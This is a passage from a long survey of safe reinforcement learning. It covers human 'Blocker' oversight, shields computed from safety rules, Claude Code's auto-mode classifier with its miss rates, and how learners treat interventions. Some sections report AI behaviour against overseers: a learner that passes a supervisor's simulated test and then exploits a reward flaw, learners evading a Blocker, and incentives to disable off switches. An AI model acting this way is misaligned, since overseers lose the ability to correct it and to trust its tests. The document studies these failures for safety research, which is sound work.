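In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, the learner attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. The human time required was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 15,900 seconds (4.4 hours).

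The middle number is small only because a new learner attempts catastrophes often. After 200,000 frames, the Pong learner attempted about one per 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, for example because it had trained on a similar game, the human would have needed to watch around the clock for 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days, to teach the Blocker to keep a paddle away from the bottom of a screen. Faster labeling helps, but Saunders and colleagues put the human limit at about 0.1 seconds per label, which would still mean two weeks without a break.

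The human's labor therefore grows as the learner becomes safer. The penalty adds to this labor because it teaches the learner to stop supplying examples. In Space Invaders, after the human blocked the learner from shooting its left-hand barrier, the learner stayed in the far left corner and rarely went near the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that waiting for it to do so would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the player in the center or on the right.

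Some dangers also appear only late in training. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can fall from ledges, learners of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a human would need about two and a half years to watch them all. Saunders said in 2020 that, for this reason, a full handover to the Blocker might be impossible in many domains. Either the human keeps watching, or something has to detect new situations and call the human back.

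### Looking ahead with a model

Saunders and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the human labor required, such as having the learner seek out catastrophes early on and having humans explain why an action is dangerous. The suggestion that has most influenced later work is that a learner with a good model of its world could recognize a catastrophic action without ever trying it, much as chemists avoid certain substances that nobody has ever been exposed to.

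The first results came from very small environments. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the next state and reward. Their learner tried random sequences of actions in this model and took the first action of the best one. A human blocked its mistakes for up to 1,000 steps before a classifier called the Blocker took over. Later, a learner without a model started from the successful runs and continued under the same Blocker.

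With the same amount of human oversight, a Blocker trained on data from the model-based learner was more accurate than one trained on data from an ordinary learner. In a small island world where the water was deadly, it classified 89% of test cases correctly after 1,000 steps of oversight, compared with 78% for the other Blocker. After 2,000 steps, the figures were 100% and 86%.

In training, the model-based system with a Blocker caused 22 catastrophes on the island, compared with 157 for the ordinary learner with a Blocker. In an even simpler world of 16 squares, the figures were 7 and 54. Part of the difference comes from faster learning, since the model-based system caused fewer catastrophes than the ordinary learner even when neither had a Blocker. The island Blocker had caught every dangerous action in its test, but the 22 catastrophes show that it missed some in the situations that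 came up in training.

A model can also help with catastrophes that are unavoidable by the time they are visible. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used a puck that must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. The puck can stop within a single step in one version of the task, but in the other it needs about 13 steps to stop from full speed, so blocking the last action before the boundary is too late. Saunders and colleagues' scheme, adapted to this task, prevented the catastrophes in the first version but failed in the second.

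Before each action, Xu and colleagues' system uses four learned models of the world to predict the next several steps, and four Blockers score every predicted step for danger. If the highest average score exceeds a threshold, a planner replaces the action while there is still time to brake. The system nearly eliminated catastrophes in both versions and also outperformed the older scheme in tests with a simulated robot arm and a four-legged walker.

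This meant that the human only had to label contact with an obstacle, which took about 0.1 seconds each time, rather than spot the decisive error behind a non-local catastrophe. The model predicted which actions would lead to contact. It therefore has to be accurate near dangers that the learner has rarely visited, and the designer has to know how many steps ahead to look.

The labeling still took a human about three hours for the puck and the arm and five for the walker, or roughly 110,000 to 180,000 labels at 0.1 seconds each. To get enough examples of danger, Xu and colleagues hid the penalty for catastrophes from the learner, so that it would not quickly learn to avoid them, and sometimes started it right next to an obstacle. This is sensible in a simulator, but with a real machine it would deliberately increase the number of dangerous attempts, each of which the human would have to catch.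 Xu and colleagues suggest using records of past accidents instead, where they exist.

### Robots that need fewer rescues

By 2026, researchers were training real robot arms with learned modules that do much of the intervening a human would otherwise do. Some of these modules closely resemble the Blocker. The world model in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) predicts the probability that the operator would take over at the next step, and the learner's policy shifts away from actions that make a takeover likely.

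In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) reduced the labor by staging failures. For each task, a person spent 30 to 60 minutes steering the arm by remote control, including some time deliberately driving it into failures. A model trained on recordings of these sessions checks the next few steps of every plan, and when the model predicts a failure, a separate recovery policy takes over. During 50 training episodes per task, failures that a person would have to fix fell by 73% on average compared with a learner without these safeguards.

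In terms of the labor formula, staging lets the designer make catastrophes as common in the data as they like, but it works only if someone can stage them harmlessly. In one task, for example, the robot had to push an object that the researchers only assumed to be fragile. In simulated versions of such tasks, the system still failed in about 880 to 3,400 episodes over a million steps of training.

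Other systems have reduced human intervention much further, though mostly intervention of a different kind. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the human effort in robot training goes into attempts that are safe but making no progress. Its module steps in when estimated progress stalls and steers the robot toward a promising situation from earlier attempts. The share of steps on which a human intervened fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the robot succeeded more often after training. A robot heading for an accident might not trigger the module, because its estimated progress could still look fine.

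The successor system reduced the human share to 0.77%, compared with 54% on the same five tasks when a human provided all the corrections. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a scheduler to choose between the learner, a controller that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, and a programmed routine for the task. The scheduler receives a small penalty for using either form of help, and the system occasionally makes the learner work unassisted to see how much it has improved.

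This is an impressive reduction, but the system still relies on an external human override as a safety backstop. A person who intervenes on fewer than 1% of steps may still have to watch all the others. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) similarly notes that total oversight work can rise even as takeovers fall, because demonstrations, labels, audits and the upkeep of automatic checks also take time.

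The human can stop watching only if something else reliably decides when to call them. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the learner learns when to request help. After 5,000 steps, it performed about as well as a learner trained under continuous monitoring. This result is good evidence of skill, but it doesn't establish that the learner would ask for help before every catastrophe. According to the 2026 survey of physical AI, nobody has shown this for such learned rules or for the judgment of human operators.

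### Doing without the labels

Large pretrained models offer another way to avoid the labor, since they already contain much knowledge about danger. One method, which needs no human labels, uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption. If the view from a car matches captions about safe driving less well than usual, the system treats the situation as dangerous.

*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested such a score on simulated racing cars whose drivers never received it. The score fell about 20 steps before a collision, but the drop was large when obstacles were far away and too small to distinguish from zero when they were near. Negating the safe captions barely changed the result. The score mostly measured whether the picture looked like a racing car on a track. The picture stops looking like that when the car goes off course, which often happens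 shortly before it hits something. A Blocker built on this score would catch some collisions for the wrong reason and would probably miss those that begin from an ordinary view of the track.

A Blocker can instead be a language model that follows written rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The Blocker checks the agent's riskier actions against more than twenty rules, such as bans on destroying data or bypassing reviews. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved.

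The system has two stages, and they show the same trade-off as the threshold in the Atari experiments. The first stage has instructions to block when in doubt. On its own, it misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and stops 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage reasons about everything the first flagged, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

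Written rules remove the need to collect training examples, but testing still requires real dangerous actions, which a fairly careful agent rarely attempts. Anthropic had only 52 to test on, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

A Blocker that follows rules doesn't inherit people's lapses, which gives it one clear advantage over a Blocker trained to imitate them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which each of 1,053 paid testers received one plainly dangerous command to approve or reject. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automatic check stopped 89%. A classifier trained on the testers' decisions would have learned to let most of the dangerous commands through.

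Anthropic also had outside specialists attack the system. After it fixed the weaknesses they found, the miss rate on their synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Correcting labels had helped in a similar way in Road Runner, but this time the failures didn't have to cause harm before they were fixed. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

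## Shields: automatic filters computed from a safety rule

A Blocker misses some dangerous actions, whether it learned from a person or follows written rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter that blocks every dangerous action, as long as its model of the environment is correct. The designer writes down a safety rule and a rough model. Before learning starts, a program uses them to compute which actions leave a way to keep the rule forever. The resulting filter, called a shield, needs no examples of catastrophes and no human at run time.

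### A game against the environment

The rule is a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. Its operators include X ("at the next step") and G ("always"), so G(level > 0) means a water tank never runs dry. Rules can also specify timing, such as "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The method only handles rules whose violation shows up after a finite number of steps, such as "never overflow". It can't handle "eventually deliver the parcel", because an undelivered parcel could still be delivered later.

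The model can be much coarser than the real environment. It lists what might happen after each action, without probabilities or rewards. Including outcomes that never occur in reality only makes the shield more cautious than necessary, but leaving out an outcome that does occur voids the guarantee.

The program turns the rule and the model into a game for two players. One player picks the learner's actions, and the other, the environment, picks any outcome that the model permits. The first player loses as soon as play breaks the rule. The winning region is the set of states from which the first player can avoid losing forever, however the environment plays. The program finds it as follows:

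1. Start with all states in which play has not yet broken the rule.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the set.
3. Repeat the second step until it removes nothing more.

The shield then allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region. This also covers non-local catastrophes. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, and the second step removes the states in which it is too late to brake, even though nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

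### A tank with four levels

Suppose the water in a tank must stay between levels 1 and 4. At each step, the water rises by 1 or 2 levels if the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by 1 level if it is closed. The environment determines which of the two possible changes occurs.

| Level | After "open" | After "closed" | The shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | open |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | both |
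| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 | closed |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 3 or 4 | closed |

Every level has a safe action, so all four belong to the winning region.

Now suppose that the valve must also keep each setting for at least two steps, to limit wear. Opening it may then add 4 levels before it can close again, which overflows the tank even from level 1. The valve can therefore never safely open, but it can't stay closed either, because the environment can drain the tank. If the valve starts open, it must eventually close, and then the same problem arises. The winning region is empty and no shield exists, even though every level has a setting that is safe for the next step. A filter that checks only one step ahead would detect the problem only after the valve had opened and the overflow could no longer be avoided.

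Adding one more level would solve the problem. With levels 1 to 5, the shield lets the valve open only at level 1 and makes it close again in time.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a larger tank. It holds up to 100 liters, water flows in at up to 2 liters per second, and the valve must keep each setting for three seconds. Their shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could then raise it to 100.

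### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces the learner's chosen action if it is unsafe, much as the human did in the Atari experiments. It also works with a learner that has finished training and has no information about the shield. The learner can instead submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield then picks the highest-ranked safe one.

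Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields enforce the rule with minimal interference. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, the action creates some chance of breaking the rule, whatever the learner does next. That environment need not be the real one. The shield blocks one-in-a-billion risks as well as likely ones, so a vague model can lead to a lot of blocking.

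They tested shields on four kinds of task:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit colored regions in order without hitting walls. One also had bombs on which it could stay for at most two steps, and the other had a moving opponent. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Only robots without a shield ever had negative rewards.
- A simulated car learned to drive around a block. With a shield it never crashed, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of training.
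- In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and could not surface without divers while it still had enough oxygen. The shielded learner never broke these rules and scored about as well as the other.
- In the water tank, learners with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

These results show that shields can take little computation and need not hurt performance, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong. The grid-world models were exact. In Seaquest, the learner had only the screen, while the shield read the depth and oxygen directly from the simulator instead of measuring them with sensors, as a real submarine would have to.

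### When some risk is unavoidable

In many environments, every action carries some risk. The winning region is then empty, so the original kind of shield has no action it can allow. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore adds probabilities to the model. For each action, a program computes the lowest risk of an accident that the learner could achieve after taking it. The shield blocks the action if δ times this risk is greater than the risk of the safest action available. It allows every action when δ = 0, actions with up to twice the lowest possible risk when δ = 0.5, and only the safest actions when δ = 1.

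A relative threshold always leaves the learner at least one action, but it allows the most risk in the most dangerous positions. A δ of 0.5 permits actions with up to twice the risk of the safest action, so the limit is 2% when the safest action has a 1% risk and 80% when it has a 40% risk.

Jansen and colleagues tried this on the game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They learned the ghosts' habits by observing them in small mazes. Leaving out which dots remained cut the shield's model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². The shield looked ten steps ahead. Over 300 training games with one ghost, the learner won 84% with the shield and 4% without. With two ghosts, the figures were 40% and 4%, and with three, 7% and 1%. With four ghosts it never won either way, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid being surrounded. In a simulated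 warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

### A limit for the whole run

This shield computes an action's risk as if the learner would act as safely as possible afterward. Jansen and colleagues warned that a series of bad choices can still break the rule with high probability, even though the shield allowed each one.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be restated with a robot on a road with three junctions. At each of the first two, the robot can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of a wreck, or a safe detour. At the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable. The designer wants to limit the total risk to 20%. Taking one shortcut brings the total to 19%, which is within the limit, but taking both brings it to 27.1%. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows both because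 each shortcut by itself raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%. To enforce the limit, the shield must keep track of whether the robot took the first shortcut.

Memory does not remove every conflict. Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some safe policy. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to a north or a south bridge. Crossing either one is certain to wreck it, it can always turn back, and the limit is 50%. A policy that crosses only the north bridge or only the south bridge stays within the limit, but one that would cross whichever bridge it reaches exceeds it. When the robot starts across the north bridge, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in the south. If the shield blocks the crossing, it may interfere with a safe policy. If it allows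 the crossing, it must block the south bridge, which interferes with the safe policy that crosses only there. When the limit is zero, the original shield enforces it without interfering with any safe policy.

One solution is to decide in advance how to allocate the permitted risk. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then adds choices from the learner's past runs, one at a time, and keeps each addition only if the worst policy it would then allow stays within the risk limit. It adds choices only between runs, because updating during a run could break the safety guarantee.

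In one test, a drone had to make deliveries under a risk limit of 20% per run. These are the results for a controller that pursued reward and ignored safety:

| Shield | Risk per run | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Original type, no avoidable risk | 0% | 21% |
| Threshold on each step | 24% | 100% |
| Heck and colleagues, built during operation | 16% | 54% |
| Heck and colleagues, built from recorded runs | 20% | 66% |

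The per-step threshold made no difference, while the new shields stayed within the limit and were far more permissive than the original type. But the limit applies to a single run, and the risk adds up over many runs. To prevent a catastrophe, the designer has to set the limit for the system's whole lifetime, which makes the original shield's limit of zero look much more attractive.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also guarantees that a safety limit holds throughout learning. It adds information about safety to the state, which turns finding the best safe policy into an ordinary learning problem in the enlarged environment. Like the method of Heck and colleagues, it requires the safety dynamics to be known.

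### How far ahead to look

Computing the risk of every action in every state takes a long time, about six hours for the largest Pac-Man shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) instead compute risks during operation, and only for situations the learner might reach soon. They used a two-player version of Snake in which each snake can turn only at crossings. While the learner's snake is still in a corridor, the shield evaluates the turns at the next crossing for every position the other snake might have reached by then.

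Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in the worst case. When the shield looked 15 steps ahead, a simple learner never collided during training, and afterward it won 96 of 100 games with the shield in place, compared with 54 for a learner trained and run without one. But there is no upper limit on how long the calculation might take, so the learner must be able to stop and wait, which a service robot in a corridor can usually do but a car on a motorway can't.

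A shield with a short horizon can also miss a danger entirely. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment where the learner picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but may end in an accident. The final policy had an accident in 40.1% of runs with shields that looked 6 to 75 steps ahead, and in none with a shield that looked 100 steps ahead. In another environment, where a spacecraft-like agent collects checkpoints near a gravity well, extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut the share of unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also cut average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

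How far ahead a shield can usefully look depends on the accuracy of its model as well as on computing power. Jansen and colleagues point out that errors in a learned model accumulate over longer horizons. The designer therefore needs a horizon long enough to reveal the danger and a model accurate enough to be trusted that far, which is difficult when the danger develops slowly.

### When the rule changes during operation

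A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each new one changes the rule about where it may drive. Preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible, because even a coarse map of the robot's surroundings has 400 squares, which allows 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) instead prepares one shield for each square. When obstacles appear, the program combines the relevant shields by keeping only the actions that all of them allow. As in the tank with the slow valve, rules that are easy to keep separately can conflict. Avoiding one obstacle may require turning left at the next step while avoiding another requires turning right. The program therefore also removes actions that lead to such dead ends, and repeats this until no remaining action leads to one.

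The shield treats everything beyond the robot's sensor range as an obstacle. If it finds no safe action under the new rule, the robot keeps using the previous shield, whose plan stays inside an area the robot has already seen. This guarantees that a safe action always exists if the obstacles don't move. Preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how finely the model divided space. During operation, each update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds and was up to five times faster than computing a new shield.

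The robot never collided in these simulations, as the proof guarantees, but it sometimes got stuck. The guarantee doesn't cover moving obstacles. Speed may also be a problem, since the model uses time steps of a tenth of a second and many updates would take longer.

### Late and noisy readings

So far, we have assumed that the shield has access to the exact state. Without it, the shield can allow an action only if the action is safe in every state that fits the available information.

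In the four-level tank, without the rule about keeping each setting for two steps, this quickly becomes restrictive. Suppose the gauge shows the level from one step ago and the valve has since been closed. If the gauge reads 2, the level is now 1 or 2, and only "open" is safe in both cases. If it reads 3, the level is now 2 or 3, and only "closed" is safe in both. The other cases also leave only one safe setting, so a shield still exists but gives the learner no choice. With a delay of two steps, the possible levels always span three values. Opening is then never safe, but keeping the valve closed eventually drains the tank, so no shield exists.

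In 2023, Steven Carr and colleagues extended shields to partial observation, and Filip Cano Córdoba and colleagues addressed delayed observation. For noisy sensors, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no decision with an estimate of how likely each action is to be safe, based on the sensor readings and logical safety rules. The shield then shifts the learner's choices toward the safer actions. This handles a doubtful reading better than a filter that must either trust it or ignore it. However, a dangerous action can still have some probability of being chosen, so the method reduces accidents without ruling them out.

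### Learning the missing parts of the model

Some shields start with an incomplete model and improve it. In the adaptive shields of Brorholt and colleagues, the designer lists the possible outcomes, and the program estimates their probabilities from the learner's experience. At first, the estimates are wide ranges. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

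The cautious version can block its own improvement, because it never collects the data that would show an action to be safe. To avoid this, the learner takes a completely random action, unchecked by the shield, on 5% of its steps. Near the gravity well, the learner's final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of runs without a shield, about 4% with the adaptive shield, and 4.5% with a shield that knew the true probabilities. But a learner that regularly bypasses its shield will sooner or later try whatever the shield was meant to prevent, so the method is reasonable for reducing ordinary accidents but wrong for preventing catastrophes.

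Caution also backfired in a simulated aircraft. The learner found a mediocre route early on, and the shield rated that route relatively safe only because there was more data about it. The shield then kept the aircraft on that route, although better ones may have existed.

Other methods try to correct the model as well as its probabilities. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a method by Stefan Pranger and colleagues that periodically updates an incorrect or incomplete model from observations and computes a new shield from it. This helps if the first errors are survivable.

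A shield can also learn the risk directly, without a model of the environment. *ProSh* (2025) uses a backup critic, a learned estimate of how safe the learner can still be. The safety guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and making the guarantee hold early in training, when the critic has little data, remains future work. The theory also covers only environments without randomness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) builds on probabilistic logic shields, which typically look only one or a few steps ahead, by training a critic to estimate whether a whole multi-step maneuver will finish safely. In a simulated city, this made training considerably safer than shielding single steps, with equal task performance. Like the Blocker, both critics can misjudge danger where they have no data.

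In *Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024), the user lists unsafe actions directly, so the shield doesn't need to predict where an action leads. The list can be incomplete because the learner is supposed to generalize from its own bad experiences, but even one experience of a real catastrophe is too many. The method also assumes that an unsafe action ends the attempt immediately, so it suits actions that do harm at once, such as hitting a wall, better than actions that lead to harm later, such as setting off toward a cliff.

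### Whether the competence has only moved

A shield still depends on a competent overseer, who must write the model and the rule in advance. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because, if the safety of an action depends on the situation, somebody has to supply information about that dependence. The two-action example supports their argument, since no learner can tell the fatal action from the safe one without outside knowledge.

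A better reply is that designing a shield often takes much less competence than doing the task. The designer of the tank's shield must know how fast water flows, but not how to run the heater efficiently, which the learner is there to find out. In Pac-Man, the safety model was smaller than the full one by a factor of about 10³⁸. Unlike a human watching a screen, the designer also does the work only once, has no time pressure, and can have other people check it.

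This reply is convincing for valves and warehouse robots, but weaker where the danger is hard to define or detect. A rule against hitting pedestrians requires a reliable way to recognize pedestrians, which the proof doesn't cover. The proof also assumes that the environment fits the model. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, any event that the model rules out therefore counts as a permanent win for the learner's side. If a pipe burst and the tank emptied faster than the model permits, the shield would allow every action from then on. A sensible designer would have the shield sound an alarm and switch to a backup instead, but that backup would need its own justification.

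Claude Code's automatic check uses written rules that can cover almost anything a software agent might do, but it lets some dangerous actions through. A shield catches every dangerous action that its model and rule describe correctly, but nobody has such a model of everything a software agent can access.

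## What the learner takes from being blocked

A block prevents harm once, but what the learning algorithm records about the block determines whether the learner proposes the same action again or takes it after the overseer has left. Some ways of recording it produce a learner that is safe only while the overseer is present.

### Four ways to record a block

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a railway line on every trip. It can drive across the tracks or take a footbridge, which earns 6 points. The overseer blocks every attempt to cross the tracks and sends the robot over the bridge instead. The robot records the average reward from each action and proposes the action with the higher average.

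The designer decides whether, after a block, the robot credits the result to the action it proposed (the tracks) or to the action the overseer carried out (the bridge). The designer also decides whether the robot receives the 6 points the trip earned or a penalty instead, say −4.

| The robot credits | No penalty | Penalty of −4 |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | Tracks 6, bridge 6 | Tracks −4, bridge 6 |
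| The executed action | Tracks unknown, bridge 6 | Tracks unknown, bridge between −4 and 6 |

Only a penalty credited to the proposed action reliably teaches the robot to take the bridge. Without the penalty, proposing the tracks earns the same on average as taking the bridge, so the robot has no reason to stop proposing them. If it breaks ties at random, it proposes the tracks on half its trips and, once the overseer leaves, drives onto them just as often. If the overseer is also the better driver, so that a blocked trip earns 7 points, the robot learns to propose the tracks every time because being blocked earns more than taking the bridge.

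If the robot credits the outcome to the executed action, it learns nothing about the tracks, because it never crosses them. Its behavior then depends on its initial guess about their value. With a guess of 10, which a designer might choose to encourage exploration, it proposes the tracks forever. Adding a penalty for being blocked makes the problem worse, because the penalty counts against the bridge, the safe choice. If half the trips involve a block, the bridge's average falls to 1. A robot with an initial guess of 2 for the tracks then prefers them, so it is blocked on every later trip and the bridge's average falls further.

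A learner may not retain a lesson from being blocked, even if the lesson was recorded correctly. In the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, learners trained under blocking kept causing catastrophes after the blocking stopped and only the penalty remained.

### Interruptions that should teach nothing

Sometimes the designer wants the learner to draw no conclusion from an interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, outdoor work therefore averages 0.5. A robot that treats the shutdowns as part of its task will stay indoors, although its owner only wanted to keep it dry. Deleting the interrupted trips from the training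 data may introduce another bias. For example, if people mostly interrupt trips that are going badly, the remaining trips make outdoor work look better than it is.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy rather than as an event in the world, so the record looks as if the robot had chosen the operator's actions itself. A learner is safely interruptible if it comes to choose the actions that would be best with no further interruptions, regardless of what triggers the interruptions or what the operator makes it do.

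A single term in the update rule can decide whether a learner has this property. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate an action's value as the reward it brought plus the discounted value of what follows:

- Q-learning uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state, s′.
- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually came next.

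When an operator forces the next action, Sarsa includes the effect in its value estimate, while Q-learning does not. Suppose γ = 0.5 and a learner can either stay where it is for 0.9 points per step, a discounted total of 1.8, or move to a second state that earns 1 per step, a total of 2 if no one intervenes. At least half the time in the second state, an operator forces the learner to take an action that earns nothing. This reduces the value of moving to at most 1.75, so Sarsa stays where it is, while Q-learning still moves. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. Their corrected version, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in its update, a′, from the learner's own policy instead of using the forced action.

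A learner that expects no further interruptions has no incentive to prevent or cause them. However, this result assumes that the reward function is already correct. If the reward for crossing the tracks leaves out the harm to a train's passengers, a safely interruptible robot will conclude that crossing is best and keep proposing it. The robot is right to learn nothing from an interruption for rain, which has nothing to do with whether the action was good. But when an overseer blocks a catastrophe, the block may be the only information about the danger that the learner ever gets, and a safely interruptible learner discards it.

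The proof also requires that every state be reachable from every other and that the learner take every action in every state infinitely often, so the stop button must sometimes fail. One schedule that satisfies the proof makes the button work with probability 1 − c/ln t at step t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, about one press in 14 fails around the millionth step and one in 28 around the trillionth. A smaller c makes failures rarer, but they never stop, so in a world with traps the learner would eventually carry out the fatal action.

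Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealized, uncomputable agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, including irreversible ones. For this agent, they use the forgiving standard described earlier, which ignores losses from past traps. They also mention a case where ignoring interruptions is the wrong goal. If the operator stops a robot every night at 2 a.m., the robot should leave its work in good order beforehand, which it won't do if it doesn't expect to be stopped.

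### Which learners work around the overseer

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to other kinds of intervention and other algorithms. The paper defines a modified-action Markov decision process, which is a standard Markov decision process with an added rule that gives the probability of each executed action, based on the current state and the learner's whole policy. Because the rule can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers an overseer who tests the learner in one situation before letting it act in another.

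A learner could gain from avoiding modifications in two ways. It could steer the world into states where the overseer has less control, for example by disabling an off switch, or it could adjust its policy so that the overseer lets it proceed. Which of these it has an incentive to do depends on the algorithm:

- Q-learning and Safe Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best without any modifications, so they have neither incentive.
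- Ordinary Sarsa takes account of later modifications but not of a modification to the current action. It has an incentive to steer the world but not to disguise its policy. In some environments it has no stable solution.
- Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and favor those with the highest total reward, have both incentives.

In one experiment, the learner chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, but 10% of the time it got the other. Completing the task earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earned one more point in either case. Whenever the learner entered reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the learner lost 3 points. The table shows what each algorithm learned in all 100 training runs and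 the average reward calculated from these payoffs.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Safe Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

A learner that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy does better by behaving well in the supervisor's test and exploiting the flaw afterward. The method doesn't aim at deception, but this policy has the highest score. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are preferable even though they score lowest, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the overseer. Their argument is convincing during development, when somebody can still correct the reward.

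Ignoring modifications can also be harmful. In another test, the learner could drink whisky that gave a small reward but made most of its later moves random. Some algorithms left their off switch alone and others avoided the whisky, but none did both. A designer can get the right behavior in both cases by choosing which action the learner is given. Q-learning ignores the modification if it is given the executed action, but if it is given the proposed action, it treats the modification as part of the environment and learns to avoid it. This works only if the modification depends on what the learner would do in the current state and not on the rest of its policy.

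The railway robot can also be trained on either the action it proposed or the action executed in its place. Penalizing the proposed action teaches the robot to avoid the tracks, but it also rewards crossing them in any way the overseer fails to notice. Saunders and colleagues penalized proposed actions, and their Road Runner learner found ways to die that the Blocker misclassified. Recording the executed action removes the incentive to evade the overseer, but the robot then doesn't learn from the block to avoid the tracks.

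The convergence proofs for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa assume that the learner keeps a table with a separate value for every action in every state, and that it carries out each action in each state infinitely often. An overseer who always blocks an action violates the second assumption, so the action's value may remain at the initial guess.

### A guarantee for when the overseer has gone

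Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed a way to record blocks so that the learner stays safe on its own. The method requires a backup policy that is safe from the starting state, even if it is useless at the task. It also requires an estimate, for each action, of how likely a catastrophe is if the backup takes over afterwards. The overseer, a program, intervenes when the proposed action is riskier than the backup's by more than a threshold η. This difference in risk is the "advantage" in the title.

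With a threshold of 5 percentage points, the program blocks an action with a 9% risk if the backup's risk is 2%, but allows one with an 88% risk if the backup's risk is 90%. A rule that blocked every action above a fixed risk would leave the learner with the backup even when the backup was no safer.

After a block, the backup takes over, but the learner's record shows the episode ending at that point with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the learner loses all future reward as well. Any standard learning algorithm can then train on these records. Once training ends and the overseer is gone, the learner's risk of catastrophe is at most

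(estimated risk of the backup) + (η + σ)/(1 − γ) + ε.

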